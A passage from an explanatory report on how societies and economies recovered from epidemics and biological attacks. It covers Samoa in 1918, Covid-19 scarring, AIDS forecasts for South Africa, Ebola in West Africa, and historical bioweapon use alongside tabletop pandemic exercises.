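There is good evidence that early restrictions did not ruin local economies, but only weak evidence that they made them richer. Velde, using different methods, also found that restrictions reduced deaths at little economic cost, probably because fewer workers fell ill. But most of the 1918 measures were milder than a Covid-19 lockdown, and the influenza killed more people of working age, so preventing an infection was worth more to employers.

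### Western Samoa

New Zealand had occupied Western Samoa, a German colony, in 1914. On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* arrived at Apia, the colony's main port, from Auckland, where influenza was spreading. According to McLane's *A blunder which amounts to a crime*, the captain told sick passengers and crew to hide their illness, and the governor, Robert Logan, kept the port open. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa imposed a quarantine with the help of local chiefs and kept it in place until late 1921, with no reported influenza deaths. Samoans lived in both territories, which were in regular contact, so the lack of a quarantine almost certainly caused the disaster in Western Samoa.

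Native officials reported 7,542 deaths, or 19.6% of the population. Colonial statisticians later judged this figure much too high, because inexperienced men had replaced officials who died and nobody had checked for duplicates. Working backwards from the 1921 census, they calculated that 31,200 Samoans were alive at the end of 1918, implying a loss of about 16%. McLane gives at least 24%, and New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2018), gives about 8,500 deaths, or 22%. All of these estimates are far above the rate in any industrial country.

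Men and leaders died in disproportionate numbers. *Reflections on a short history of epidemics in Samoa* (Thomas, 2021) reports that influenza killed 30% of adult men, 25% of adult women and 45% of the *matai*, or chiefs. Of 220 Samoan pastors in active service, 103 died. Only seven of the 30 members of the Faipule, an advisory body somewhat like a parliament, survived, according to RNZ's *100 years since boat unleashed the Spanish flu on Samoa*. Much of the chiefs' knowledge had been passed down by word of mouth, so some of it was lost when they died. Plantations became overgrown and houses fell into disrepair.

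European planters in Samoa warned of bankruptcy unless they could import labourers, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Before the epidemic, the administration had required every Samoan man to spend Monday mornings hunting the rhinoceros beetle, which kills coconut palms. The hunt stopped for about three months, and the planters said the beetles would multiply.

The trade figures are less bleak. Exports of copra, the dried coconut flesh that was the territory's main product, rose from 9,370 tons in 1918 to 16,356 tons in 1919, the highest in at least a decade. The epidemic had left the coconut palms intact, as the Black Death left England's fields, so survivors could still gather the nuts. Some of the 1919 total may have been stock that merchants had been unable to ship during the war, since copra exports then fell to about 7,400 tons a year in 1920 and 1921, roughly a fifth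 below the average for 1914 to 1918. Cocoa exports fell by a third, from 1,207 tons in 1917 to 795 in 1918, and barely recovered in 1919.

The population recovered quickly. By the start of 1926 there were 36,688 Samoans in the territory, about 400 fewer than the corrected figure for just before the epidemic, and by the end of that year there were about 38,000. If 31,200 people had survived, the population had grown by about 2.3% a year, more than twice the fastest rate in the earlier table of recovery times. Most children had lived through the epidemic, births far outnumbered deaths, and, unlike plague in medieval Europe, influenza did not return every few years to kill another tenth of the people.

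The political effects lasted longer. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand reference site, the deaths of older chiefs made way for leaders who knew more about European customs. Many Samoans blamed New Zealand for the epidemic. In 1929 the Mau, a movement against colonial rule, petitioned King George V and listed the epidemic as its first complaint. McLane thinks the memory of 1918 helped sustain the movement until independence in 1962. New Zealand also put money into health care after the epidemic, and by 1925 every village had a women's health committee. Thomas credits these committees with keeping up children's vaccinations for decades.

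Daily life in Western Samoa broke down for some weeks, and McLane writes that the territory "collapsed". This was not a collapse in the sense used here, which has to last, because Samoans were exporting copra again within a year. New Zealand still governed the territory, and ships kept bringing supplies. Most households grew their own food and did not rely on electricity, so Samoa's recovery is weak evidence that a city could cope with losing a fifth of its people.

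### Output and deaths during Covid-19

Covid-19 caused a much larger fall in output for each death than the 1918 influenza did. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It normally grows by roughly 3% a year, so it ended up about 6% below what forecasters had expected. There were about fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of the world's population, including deaths from disrupted care as well as from infection. A death rate of 0.2% would lower output by only about 0.6% according to the equation for 1918.

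Governments closed far more businesses in 2020 than American cities had in 1918, and people in richer countries could afford to stay at home for longer. Services such as restaurants, hotels and air travel also made up more of the economy, and most of them stop earning when customers avoid crowds. The number of deaths alone is therefore a poor guide to how much output will fall in a pandemic. A society can choose to accept lower output to save lives, as many did, or individuals can make that choice themselves.

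Economic output also recovered quickly. World output passed its 2019 level in 2021, less than two years into the pandemic, while the disease was still killing large numbers of people. The United States passed its 2019 level in the first half of that year and the euro area towards the end of it.

### Scarring after Covid-19

Economists use "scarring" to mean a loss of output, skills or health that lasts after the immediate crisis ends. An economy can pass its old level of output and still be scarred, because it would have grown more without the pandemic. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* of June 2025 projected that by 2027, income per person in high-income countries would be roughly what forecasters had expected before the pandemic. In developing countries, it would be 6% below those earlier forecasts, and those other than China might need about two decades to recover their losses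 from the 2020s.

The poorest countries have done worst even when measured against their own past incomes, which is a less demanding standard. The World Bank's January 2026 edition reports that nearly all advanced economies had higher incomes per person at the end of 2025 than in 2019, while about a quarter of developing economies had lower ones. Disease does not explain the whole shortfall, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised food and fuel prices, and higher interest rates then made debts harder to service.

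School closures may have done harm that will not show up in output for years. In 2022 the World Bank and several partners estimated that the share of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries who could not read a simple text had risen from 57% before the pandemic to 70%. They relied on a simulation because few of those countries had tested enough children. The United States has better data from its national tests. In 2024, thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds there scored 8 points lower in mathematics and 5 points lower in reading than that age group had in 2019. Reading scores had begun to fall before 2019 and kept falling after schools reopened, so closures can be only part of the reason.

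The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that global life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021. Life expectancy reflects death rates in a given year and rebounds when they return to normal, so it is a poor measure of lasting harm to survivors. Long Covid, the symptoms that can persist for months or years after an infection, is a better indicator. The organization estimates that it affects about 6 in every 100 people who catch Covid-19, but definitions differ and many of those affected get better.

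Some evidence suggests that the 1918 influenza also did lasting harm of this kind. Correia and colleagues cite work by the economist Douglas Almond, who found that Americans who were in the womb during the pandemic grew up to have less education and did worse at work than people born slightly earlier or later. The comparison is open to doubt because many men were away on military service in 1918, which may have changed which families were having children. Other researchers found a lasting rise in poverty in the Swedish regions that suffered most from the pandemic.

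### Why output recovered so quickly

The main reason for the fast recovery from Covid-19 may be that nearly all workers survived. About three-quarters of Americans who died of the disease were 65 or older. When restrictions ended, employees could return to their jobs, and their employers' buildings and machines were undamaged. Food, water and power systems had staff shortages but kept running, which allowed other businesses to reopen.

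Governments could also borrow. By late 2021, extra spending and tax relief in advanced economies had exceeded a tenth of a year's output, against about 3% in low-income countries, according to the IMF. Wage subsidies and loans kept firms from closing and let employees return to their old jobs. This support depended on lenders expecting the state to survive and repay them, and on tax offices and banks still being able to send money to millions of people. It increased government debt and, by most accounts, caused some of the inflation that followed.

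Remote work kept many offices going during Covid-19. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, with much lower shares in poorer countries. In 1918 hardly anyone had that option. Remote work reduces the number of people at risk, but those at home still depend on people who have to leave home to work, such as those who run power stations and deliver food.

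Vaccines made the recovery safer and more durable, but output had already rebounded strongly in the third quarter of 2020, months before the first mass vaccinations. Estimates of how many lives vaccines saved differ widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates between 14.4 and 19.8 million in the first year. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimates about 2.5 million between 2020 and 2024. Even the lower figure implies a large benefit. Vaccines also persuaded many people that it was safe to travel and eat out again.

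Apart from their younger populations, poorer countries had less of almost all these supports, and many have recovered more slowly. This fits the idea that the supports mattered, but does not show which mattered most. An extreme pandemic could weaken several of them at once. If many tax officials, vaccine workers and power engineers were dead or afraid to work, a government might be unable to borrow or to deliver what it had bought.

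### Interest rates in the decades after a pandemic

Most studies of 1918 and Covid-19 follow the economy for a few years. In *Longer-Run Economic Consequences of Pandemics*, Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor (2020) looked for effects that last for decades. They used European interest rate records since the fourteenth century to study pandemics that had each killed at least 100,000 people. Their main measure was the natural rate of interest, which is roughly the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps an economy growing steadily without raising inflation. It cannot be observed directly, so they estimated it from actual interest rates.

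They found that after a pandemic the natural rate fell for about twenty years, to around 1.5 percentage points below where it would otherwise have been, and took roughly another twenty to return. Real wages gradually rose. Nothing similar happened after major wars. The economists think this is because wars destroy buildings and machines as well as people, while pandemics leave the survivors with more equipment each. An extra machine is worth less when there are fewer people to operate it, so the return on investment falls. Anxious survivors may also save more, which lowers interest rates further.

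How far this result applies to a modern pandemic depends on which past pandemics produce it. The record includes the Black Death, the plague in northern Italy in the 1620s and the last great plagues of London and Marseille, all of which came before industrialisation. Some of these killed a large share of the people in the places they reached, while the later cholera and influenza pandemics generally killed far smaller shares. In Europe, the effects of the 1918 influenza are hard to isolate over twenty years because the same period includes the aftermath of the First World War, the Great Depression and preparations for the Second World War.

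How far the return on equipment falls depends on how many workers die. The following calculation uses the same exponent as the Black Death example and assumes that equipment receives a third of output and earns 5% a year. If 40% of workers die and all the equipment survives, the return falls to about 3.6%, a drop close to the one Jordà and his colleagues found. If 2% of workers die, it falls only to 4.93%, and if 0.2% die, the change is too small to notice.

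Barro and colleagues found a large short-term effect in 1918 to 1920. At a death rate of 2.1%, the return on short-term government bills, after inflation, was about 14 percentage points lower. But inflation was about 21 points higher at the same death rate, so lenders lost mainly because prices rose faster than they had expected, which has little to do with a shortage of workers. After Covid-19, real interest rates rose from 2022 as central banks fought inflation. A few years of higher rates cannot refute a prediction about decades, but if rates do eventually fall because of Covid-19, the reason would have to be that people became more cautious and saved more, not that labour was scarce.

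## AIDS in southern Africa and Ebola in West Africa

Before Covid-19, experts forecast that two epidemics could bring disaster to whole countries in Africa. In 2003, economists thought that AIDS could ruin South Africa within three generations. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Ebola could infect 1.4 million people in Liberia and Sierra Leone within four months. Neither disaster happened, but both forecasts described what would happen if nobody intervened, and people did. The outcome therefore does not by itself show that the reasoning was wrong.

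HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys the immune system slowly, and without treatment the median time from infection to death is about ten years. In South Africa the share of people aged 15 to 49 who carried the virus rose from about 1% in 1990 to about 20% in 2000. In Zimbabwe the share reached 25%. Hardly anyone in either country could get effective drugs at the time, so a fifth or more of working-age adults faced an early death, and most of them had children.

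### How parents' deaths could ruin an economy

Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach argued in *The long-run economic costs of AIDS*, a 2003 World Bank working paper, that most economists had badly underestimated the damage. Earlier studies counted the workers who would die, but Bell and his colleagues were more concerned with what those workers would no longer teach their children. They explain their model in a later book chapter, *Thinking About the Long-Run Economic Costs of AIDS*.

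The model follows families through generations of thirty years. Young adults pair off and have children. If AIDS kills a parent, it does so when the children have just started school. The surviving adults then decide how much of their income to consume and how much schooling to give the children, who work when they are not at school. The skill of the next generation of adults is:

*λ*(next) = *z* × *e* × 2*λ* + 1

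Here *λ* is the skill of each adult in the parents' generation, *e* is the share of a full school career that the child completes, and *z* measures how strongly adults pass on their skills. Someone who never attends school has a skill of 1, regardless of who raised them. From South African data for 1960 to 1990, the economists estimated *z* at 0.818 and the average adult's skill in 1990 at 3.14. With these values, children who complete 64% of their schooling reach a skill of about 4.3, while those who complete 20% reach only about 2.0, less than their parents had.

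Output in the model is proportional to skill, so a badly schooled generation is also poor. If its income is low enough, parents send their own children to work, and the family stays poor. AIDS can push a growing economy into this trap in three ways. Fewer adults have to support the same number of children, and those adults have less time to pass on what they know. Parents who expect their children to die young also have less reason to pay for school.

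The economists assumed that relatives would share the care of all children equally, an assumption they called "nothing short of heroic" for a country just emerging from apartheid. Without such sharing, a child who lost both parents would get no schooling, and neither would that child's descendants.

### The forecast for South Africa

The simulation compares three cases. In the first, there is no AIDS. In the second, parents realise in 1990 how many of their children will die young. In the third, they don't realise this until 2020. The table gives family income as a percentage of its 1990 level without AIDS.

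| Year | No AIDS | AIDS, parents expect the worst from 1990 | AIDS, parents expect the worst from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 118 | 105 |
| 2020 | 132 | 80 | 155 |
| 2050 | 240 | 58 | 136 |
| 2080 | 424 | 58 | 109 |

Income is higher at first with AIDS because each surviving couple has more children in its care, and many of these children work. By 2050, in the second case, nobody has any schooling. Family income is then a little over half its 1990 level, and each couple supports almost nine children instead of three or four, so income per head is less than a third of what it was.

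According to the Mail & Guardian's *Aids* (2003), the 2003 paper warned of "a complete economic collapse" within three generations if South Africa did nothing, but the National Treasury disputed this, saying that other studies, some by the World Bank, had found much milder effects. The final version of the paper, *The Long-Run Economic Costs of AIDS* (2006), projected that the economy would shrink by half in about four generations. It also estimated that the country could prevent this by spending about 4% of its output on fighting the disease and supporting needy families.

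### Why other economists expected survivors to gain

Most earlier models had predicted nearly the opposite: AIDS would slow growth in total output by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points a year but speed up growth in output per person, because each survivor would have more land and machinery. The same mechanism raised English incomes after the Black Death.

The economist Alwyn Young made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Gift of the Dying* (2005). He accepted that orphans would get less education, but argued that AIDS would also reduce the number of births, since people would avoid unprotected sex and a labour shortage would make women's working time more valuable. With fewer children to provide for, South Africans could afford more for each person. Young found that this gain outweighed the harm from orphans' lost schooling, even on his most pessimistic assumptions about that loss.

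Much of the disagreement came from the models' assumptions. Bell and colleagues left out land and machinery, so the survivors in their model had nothing extra to inherit. The family sizes they report also imply about three children per couple with or without AIDS, whereas Young let births fall. *The impact of AIDS on development* (2010) shows how much such assumptions affect the results. It starts from the kind of model that usually favours survivors, then adds spending on health care and the weaker incentive to study when lives are short. For South Africa, the model predicts no dramatic effect on growth in the short term but a "truly devastating" one later.

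In *AIDS in Africa* (2005), UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, set out three scenarios to 2025 rather than a single forecast.

### Life expectancy

Life expectancy in South Africa fell by about a decade, from just over 63 years in 1990 to under 54 in 2004, and has since returned to 64, according to University of Cape Town estimates reported in GroundUp's *South Africans are living longer, mostly thanks to HIV treatment*. The national statistics office reports a similar recovery, from 53.6 years in 2005 to 66.5 in 2024, according to Xinhua's *South Africa sees significant rise in life expectancy due to HIV response* (2024).

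Whether South Africa's life expectancy has fully recovered depends on the estimate used for 1990. The Global Burden of Disease study puts it at 67.7 years in 1990 and 66.6 in 2023, according to Medical Brief's *Lifestyle diseases bring down SA life expectancy* (2025). By those figures, it had still not recovered after 33 years, and had gone from three years above the world average to seven below it.

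Life expectancy in Botswana took about as long to recover. World Bank figures in HistorySaid's *Botswana Highest Life Expectancy* show a peak of 63.7 years in 1984 that the country did not pass until 2016. By 2023 it had reached 69.2. In Lesotho and Eswatini, which have the highest HIV infection rates in the world, life expectancy was still just under 60 in 2022.

Mortality figures for the worst years of the AIDS epidemic are unreliable in many countries. In a lecture at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (2008), the demographer Ian Timaeus noted that estimates of life expectancy in Zimbabwe in 2004 ranged from 33 to 39 years. The World Health Organization put a fifteen-year-old Zambian boy's chance of dying before 60 at between 58% and 78%, although Zambia had few data on adult deaths. Mortality clearly rose enormously, but the size of the fall in life expectancy and the length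 of the recovery are both uncertain by several years.

### Output, orphans and government

The collapse in output that the harshest simulation predicted did not happen. South African income per person was higher in 2019 than in 1990, though it stagnated for most of the decade before 2019, which most economists blame on power cuts, corruption and weak investment. Botswana's economy kept growing. According to a 2006 calculation, Botswana's population was starting to shrink slightly, but the 2011 census showed that it had grown by 1.9% a year since 2001. Zimbabwe's economy contracted severely between about 1999 and 2008, but during that time the government was seizing commercial farms and printing money until the currency became worthless. Neighbouring Botswana avoided any such contraction despite an equally severe epidemic.

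In the third case in the table, adults are slightly more productive in 2020 than they would have been without AIDS, and the decline comes later, so growth up to 2020 cannot refute it. The forecast's assumptions are easier to test.

Bell and colleagues expected that in a mature epidemic only 29% of South African children in nuclear families would keep both parents through childhood, and 19% would lose both. At the worst point, around 2009, roughly a fifth of children had lost at least one parent and about one in twenty had lost both. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the surveys included small children who might still lose a parent before growing up, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

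No government in the region fell because of AIDS, and South Africa and Botswana held regular elections throughout the epidemic. South African President Thabo Mbeki disputed the science of HIV and delayed treatment for several years, until pressure from activists, doctors and patients led his government to announce a treatment plan in November 2003. The delay was a serious political failure, but it does not show that disease had destroyed the state's ability to govern, because the government had the means to act sooner.

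### Treatment or a mistaken model

Antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying, are the main reason mortality did not follow the forecast. The best evidence comes from northern KwaZulu-Natal, one of the worst-affected parts of South Africa. *The burden of HIV mortality following the rollout of antiretroviral therapy* uses records of 93,903 adults from 2001 to 2014. After public treatment began in 2004, life expectancy at age 15 rose by 15 years for men and 17 for women. Fewer deaths from HIV and tuberculosis, which often kills people with HIV, accounted for 80% of the gain among men and 91% among women. By 2014 men's life expectancy was only about a year below that of men without HIV, though the estimate is imprecise. General improvements in living conditions are unlikely to have produced such a large and rapid gain, or one so concentrated in two diseases.

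The forecast also seems to have started from mortality figures that were too high. It relied on a projection that, at the death rates expected in 2010, 79% of South African fifteen-year-olds would die before 60. That implies a life expectancy at birth of about 40, if nine in ten children reach 15, those who die before 60 do so at 37 on average, and the rest live to 73. Actual life expectancy never fell much below 54. Treatment explains part of this fourteen-year gap, and perhaps most of it, because deaths would have kept rising for some years without it.

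In the simulation's second case, South African children growing up after 1990 complete only 20% of their schooling. In reality, nearly all children of primary-school age kept attending school through the 1990s and early 2000s. Treatment cannot explain this, because their parents were dying in large numbers and few could get drugs. Grandparents, often living on a state pension, took in many of the orphans, and from 1998 the government also paid a grant for poor children. Parents may also have kept sending children to school out of habit or hope, without weighing the odds that each child would live to 50. The model was wrong about schooling, or at least wrong for a country with pensions and grants. Its schooling figures matter more than its mortality figures, because lower schooling produces almost all of the simulated decline.

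Young's forecast has not had a fair test either. Treatment kept alive most of the workers whose deaths he expected to make labour scarce. South Africa's unemployment rate was also above a fifth of the workforce for most of this period, so even heavy mortality might not have raised wages much.

South Africa paid for most of its own treatment programme, while many poorer countries relied on the US government and the Global Fund, an international body that finances health programmes. All of them depended on drugs that foreign laboratories had developed and Indian manufacturers sold at a small fraction of the original price. When Bell and colleagues worked out how South Africa could avert collapse, they assumed it would receive no foreign grants. That assumption was cautious for South Africa but would have been unrealistic for Malawi or Mozambique.

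### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign governments have since begun to withdraw this money. International assistance for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) reports that low- and middle-income countries have 4.3 billion dollars less than they need, and that prevention has been hit hardest. Community organisations, which often reach people whom clinics do not, were among the first to lose funding.

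The cuts had not reversed the overall trend by late 2026. UNAIDS still reports that new infections and deaths are falling, with 32.1 million of the world's roughly 40 million people with HIV on treatment. But deaths lag infections by years, so someone infected in 2026 because a prevention programme closed might not die until the mid-2030s. People who lose their treatment would fall ill sooner.

Maclang (2026), a dissertation at the London School of Economics, estimated that if the United States withdrew all of its aid, life expectancy would fall by a year or more in six countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and by about six and a half years in Zimbabwe. Actual cuts have been much smaller, and governments could replace some of the money. Still, a loss of six years would undo much of Zimbabwe's recovery, even if the virus did not change.

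Lenacapavir, a new drug injected twice a year, prevents HIV infection, and 175,000 people in nine African countries had received it by October 2026. UNAIDS expects generic versions to cost $40 per person a year in eligible countries from 2027. The drug's effect on the epidemic will depend on whether clinics still have the staff to deliver it.

### Ebola and the fear of working together

Ebola kills within weeks and spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is sick or has died from it. Between 2014 and 2016 it infected some 28,600 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and killed more than 11,300. In the countryside of Liberia, perhaps the worst-hit of the three, it killed only about 2 in every 1,000 people, close to the share of the world's population that the Covid-19 pandemic killed in its first two years.

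By the same calculation as in the worked example for the Black Death, losing 0.2% of workers would reduce farm output by little more than 0.1%. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated that rice production fell by 12% in Liberia, 8% in Sierra Leone and 4% in Guinea, as Rice Today reported in *Averting hunger in Ebola-hit countries*. The estimate for Lofa, Liberia's main rice-growing area, was about 20%. These figures come from a simulation, not from measured harvests. In a rapid survey in November 2014, the aid organisation Mercy Corps found that rice yields (the harvest per hectare) had fallen by 10 to 25%.

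Most of the damage came from fear of infection. Liberian farmers clear, plant and harvest rice in teams called *kuu*, whose members work on one another's land in return for food or the same help. In 2014 and 2015 many farmers were afraid to gather in groups. *Impact of the West African Ebola Epidemic on Agricultural Production* (De la Fuente, Jacoby and Lawin, 2019) tested this explanation by combining a national survey of 3,122 farming households with counts of burials in each district. Where more people had died, households used less team or hired labour for clearing and planting, planted less of their land with rice and harvested less per hectare.

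The measured effects are modest. The economists estimated that yields were 6% lower where there were ten times as many deaths per 1,000 people, although their coefficient implies about 13% if they used natural logarithms for deaths, as they seem to have done for yields. Households were more likely to plant nothing than to abandon a standing crop. Nine percent said they had grown no rice because Ebola was in their community, while among those who did plant, only 1% harvested nothing and 3% did not finish harvesting. Districts with many deaths may have differed from others in ways the survey could not capture, since it had no comparable farm data from before the epidemic.

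Fear and official restrictions hurt the rest of the economy. In August 2014 Liberia's government declared a state of emergency, closed its land borders and schools, and quarantined the worst-affected areas, according to the World Food Programme's *Liberia JFSA 2014* (2014). Airlines stopped flying in. Economic growth in 2014 fell from 5.9% before the crisis to 2.2% in Liberia, and by more than seven percentage points to 4% in Sierra Leone, according to Mongabay's *Meager post-Ebola harvests worsen food insecurity in West Africa* (2015). By December the FAO counted half a million people in the region as severely short of food because of Ebola.

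### Health workers and other diseases

Ebola killed health workers at a far higher rate than the general population because they touched the sick. The economists David Evans, Markus Goldstein and Anna Popova estimated in 2015 that Liberia had lost about 8% of its doctors, nurses and midwives, and Sierra Leone about 7%. Both countries had very few to begin with. Population mortality greatly understates the harm done when a district with only two doctors loses one of them.

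Other patients also lost care. The authorities turned some clinics and hospitals into Ebola treatment centres, and people with malaria and women in labour avoided the rest because they feared catching Ebola there. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that if access to care had halved, about 10,600 more people would have died of malaria, HIV and tuberculosis across the three countries, almost as many as died of Ebola. The halving was an assumption, and nobody counted these deaths directly, but the total is plausible because malaria was already a major killer and early treatment usually cures it.

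### The years after Ebola

Farming seems to have recovered faster than incomes. When de la Fuente and colleagues added households interviewed later in 2016, many of which were probably describing that year's crop, the link between Ebola deaths and rice yields shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the effect was fading. But these households made up only 8% of the larger sample, so such a big change may also mean the original estimate was fragile.

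Rural poverty in Liberia rose from 70% in the first half of 2014 to 82% in the first half of 2016, although average consumption hardly changed. Food consumption fell more in districts with many Ebola deaths, and the fall was steepest where farmers grew a lot of rice. This pattern suggests the epidemic caused part of the increase in poverty.

National output took longer to recover, for reasons that often had little to do with disease. Sierra Leone's economy shrank by about a fifth in 2015, mainly because iron-ore prices collapsed and its largest mines closed. Liberia was also hurt by falling prices for its iron ore and rubber, and it lost the money United Nations peacekeepers had spent there as they left. Its output per person was still below the 2013 level at the end of the decade. Its institutions held up better, and in 2017 and 2018 Liberia carried out its first peaceful transfer of power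 between elected presidents in more than seventy years.

### Help from outside

After an initial delay, Liberia received hundreds of millions of dollars in aid. De la Fuente and colleagues note that this response was widely thought essential to stopping the epidemic. The United States sent troops to build treatment centres in Liberia, and Britain did the same in Sierra Leone. Local people also did a great deal, above all by changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. New infections in parts of Liberia were already falling before many of the foreign centres opened, so outside help was not the only reason the epidemic ended.

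Fear also led outside helpers to leave. In August 2014 AfricaRice, a research organisation, withdrew its regional and international scientists from Liberia and Sierra Leone for their safety. One of its scientists, who was assisting Sierra Leone's agricultural research institute, told Rice Today that the withdrawal had affected planned work. The outbreak was in three small countries, and the scientists' own homes were safe. Foreign staff would have more reason to leave and stay away if the same disease were killing their families.

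Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together had about 0.3% of the world's people, so the rest of the world could send food, money and doctors with little strain. It could also supply southern Africa with drugs for decades while its own factories and laboratories worked normally. Neither case shows how a society would recover if its suppliers and donors were in the same trouble. An extreme worldwide pandemic could also restart the AIDS epidemic, because more than 30 million people now stay alive by taking drugs that many of their countries do not make.

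## Biological weapons: past use and simulated attacks

None of the epidemics described so far began as an attack. Deliberately spread disease has killed far fewer people than natural disease, and no known biological attack has caused a society to collapse. Most evidence about what a much larger attack might do comes from exercises in which officials and experts act out a fictional outbreak.

### Attacks on China and Soviet war plans

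In the early 1940s, the Japanese army carried out the largest known biological attacks. In Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai, plague killed just over 100 people in late 1940, and the authorities sealed off the affected quarter and burned it. After an attack on Changde in 1941, doctors identified only a handful of deaths in the first weeks, but Chinese researchers later listed 7,643 dead in the city and surrounding countryside. In 2002, a Tokyo court accepted that the army had used biological weapons but refused to compensate the victims.

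Estimates of the total death toll range from around ten thousand to more than half a million. The higher figures are hard to check because the war had displaced millions of people, and hungry refugees were already dying of many diseases. Even half a million deaths would have been about 0.1% of China's population, in a war that killed perhaps 15 million Chinese people or more. China's government had already lost its capital and richest provinces to the invasion, but it kept fighting. The weapons also harmed the side that used them. One captured soldier said that some 1,700 Japanese troops died of disease in 1942 after entering an area their own army had attacked.

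The Soviet Union prepared for attacks on a far larger scale. Its programme, which the American think tank CNAS (2024) calls "shockingly large", employed tens of thousands of people, most of them after Moscow had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official who left for the United States in 1992, said that planners reserved contagious diseases for distant cities in a total war. Nuclear strikes might by then have destroyed many of the hospitals and government offices needed to contain an epidemic. Alibek's account is difficult to verify in detail, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. These plans are the closest known case of a state preparing to cause societal collapse, though the Soviet Union never carried them out.

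In April 1979 anthrax from the Soviet programme escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed 68 people, according to Liptak in *Pathogen induced collapse*. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Yeltsin admitted only thirteen years later that the military was responsible.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) counts 22 cases and five deaths. The disruption was large relative to the number of casualties. A Senate office building closed for about three months and Washington's main mail-sorting centre for more than two years, and thousands of people took antibiotics as a precaution. The FBI later put the damage at more than a billion dollars, or over 200 million dollars per death.

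This loss was small for the country as a whole, about 0.01% of a year's output. The effect on policy lasted longer. *Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) reports that the government "opened the treasury's floodgates" to pay for defences against biological attack, but that official reviews after the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic still found many of the old weaknesses.

After the anthrax letters killed five people, a mail centre stayed closed for two years because the building had to be made safe and its workers had to be convinced that it was. Closing a power station or a water-treatment works for that long would do far more harm. But anthrax does not normally spread between people, so the outbreak could not grow, and sorting centres elsewhere in the country could take over some of the work. The letters are therefore better evidence about cleaning up a few buildings than about the effects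 of a contagious attack.

### Why the record is weak evidence

States able to cause a large epidemic have mostly chosen not to. CNAS says states remain unlikely to attempt a large attack soon because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that these weapons inspire disgust and that the disease could spread back to the country that released it, though it argues that these restraints are becoming outdated in some respects. The restraints may also fail when a government expects to lose a war, and they do little to deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

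Such groups have tried to use biological weapons. In 1984, followers of an Indian guru poisoned restaurant food in an Oregon town, and 751 people fell ill but none died. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax but harmed nobody, and it then turned to a chemical weapon. These attempts failed or did limited harm mainly because the attackers lacked skill or did not aim to kill, so they provide little evidence of what a capable group could do.

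The period without a catastrophic attack is also short, at about 86 years since the attack on Ningbo. If the chance of an attack causing a collapse had been 3.4% in each of those years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none (0.966^86 ≈ 0.05). That annual risk amounts to roughly 29% over a decade. The true risk was probably far lower, but the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that it was. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful when the technology is changing.

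### What the exercises were for

Tabletop exercises became a common way of filling this gap. In June 2001, a few months before the anthrax letters, four American organisations held Dark Winter at an air force base outside Washington. Former senior officials played the president's National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), who helped design the exercise, write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that it was meant to examine the problems such an attack would pose for senior policymakers. In *Unprepared*, the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff describes a further aim, writing that people who favoured stronger biodefence needed to convince officials of the danger of an event that had never happened and whose likelihood was almost impossible to judge.

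Clade X, in May 2018, had a similar format. Ten current and former American leaders advised a fictional president on a pandemic that an extremist group had started. The exercise was meant to illustrate the policies that could prevent a pandemic or limit its consequences, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*.

More recent exercises have focused on artificial intelligence (AI). At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, gave 14 leaders and experts a scenario in which terrorists had used AI tools to help engineer a virus, mainly to discuss how to prevent misuse of these tools. RAND, a research institute, held ten exercises called Viral Uplift with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a virus generated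 with AI escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND wanted to know how the United States should prepare.

### How many people die in the scenarios

The table compares the tolls in three of these exercises and in an earlier one that NTI held in Munich in 2022.

| Exercise | Cases | Deaths | Share of population | End of the scenario |
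|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | 16,000 in the United States | About 4,800 at the assumed fatality rate | 0.002% of Americans | Day 13, with vaccine exhausted |
| Clade X, 2018 | About 1.5 billion at the assumed fatality rate | 150 million | 2% of the world | Month 20, without a vaccine |
| NTI, 2022 | 2.2 billion | 120 million | 1.5% of the world | Month 20 |
| NTI, 2025 | 857 million | 60 million | 0.7% of the world | Month 13, as vaccination began |

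The 60 million deaths in the 2025 exercise exceed most estimates for the 1918 influenza, but the world now has more than four times as many people. As a share of humanity, the toll is about a third of the 2.1% that Barro and colleagues estimated for 1918. If the population then grew by 0.5% a year, it would return to its previous size in about a year and a half. Recovering from the deaths in Clade X would take about four years at the same rate.

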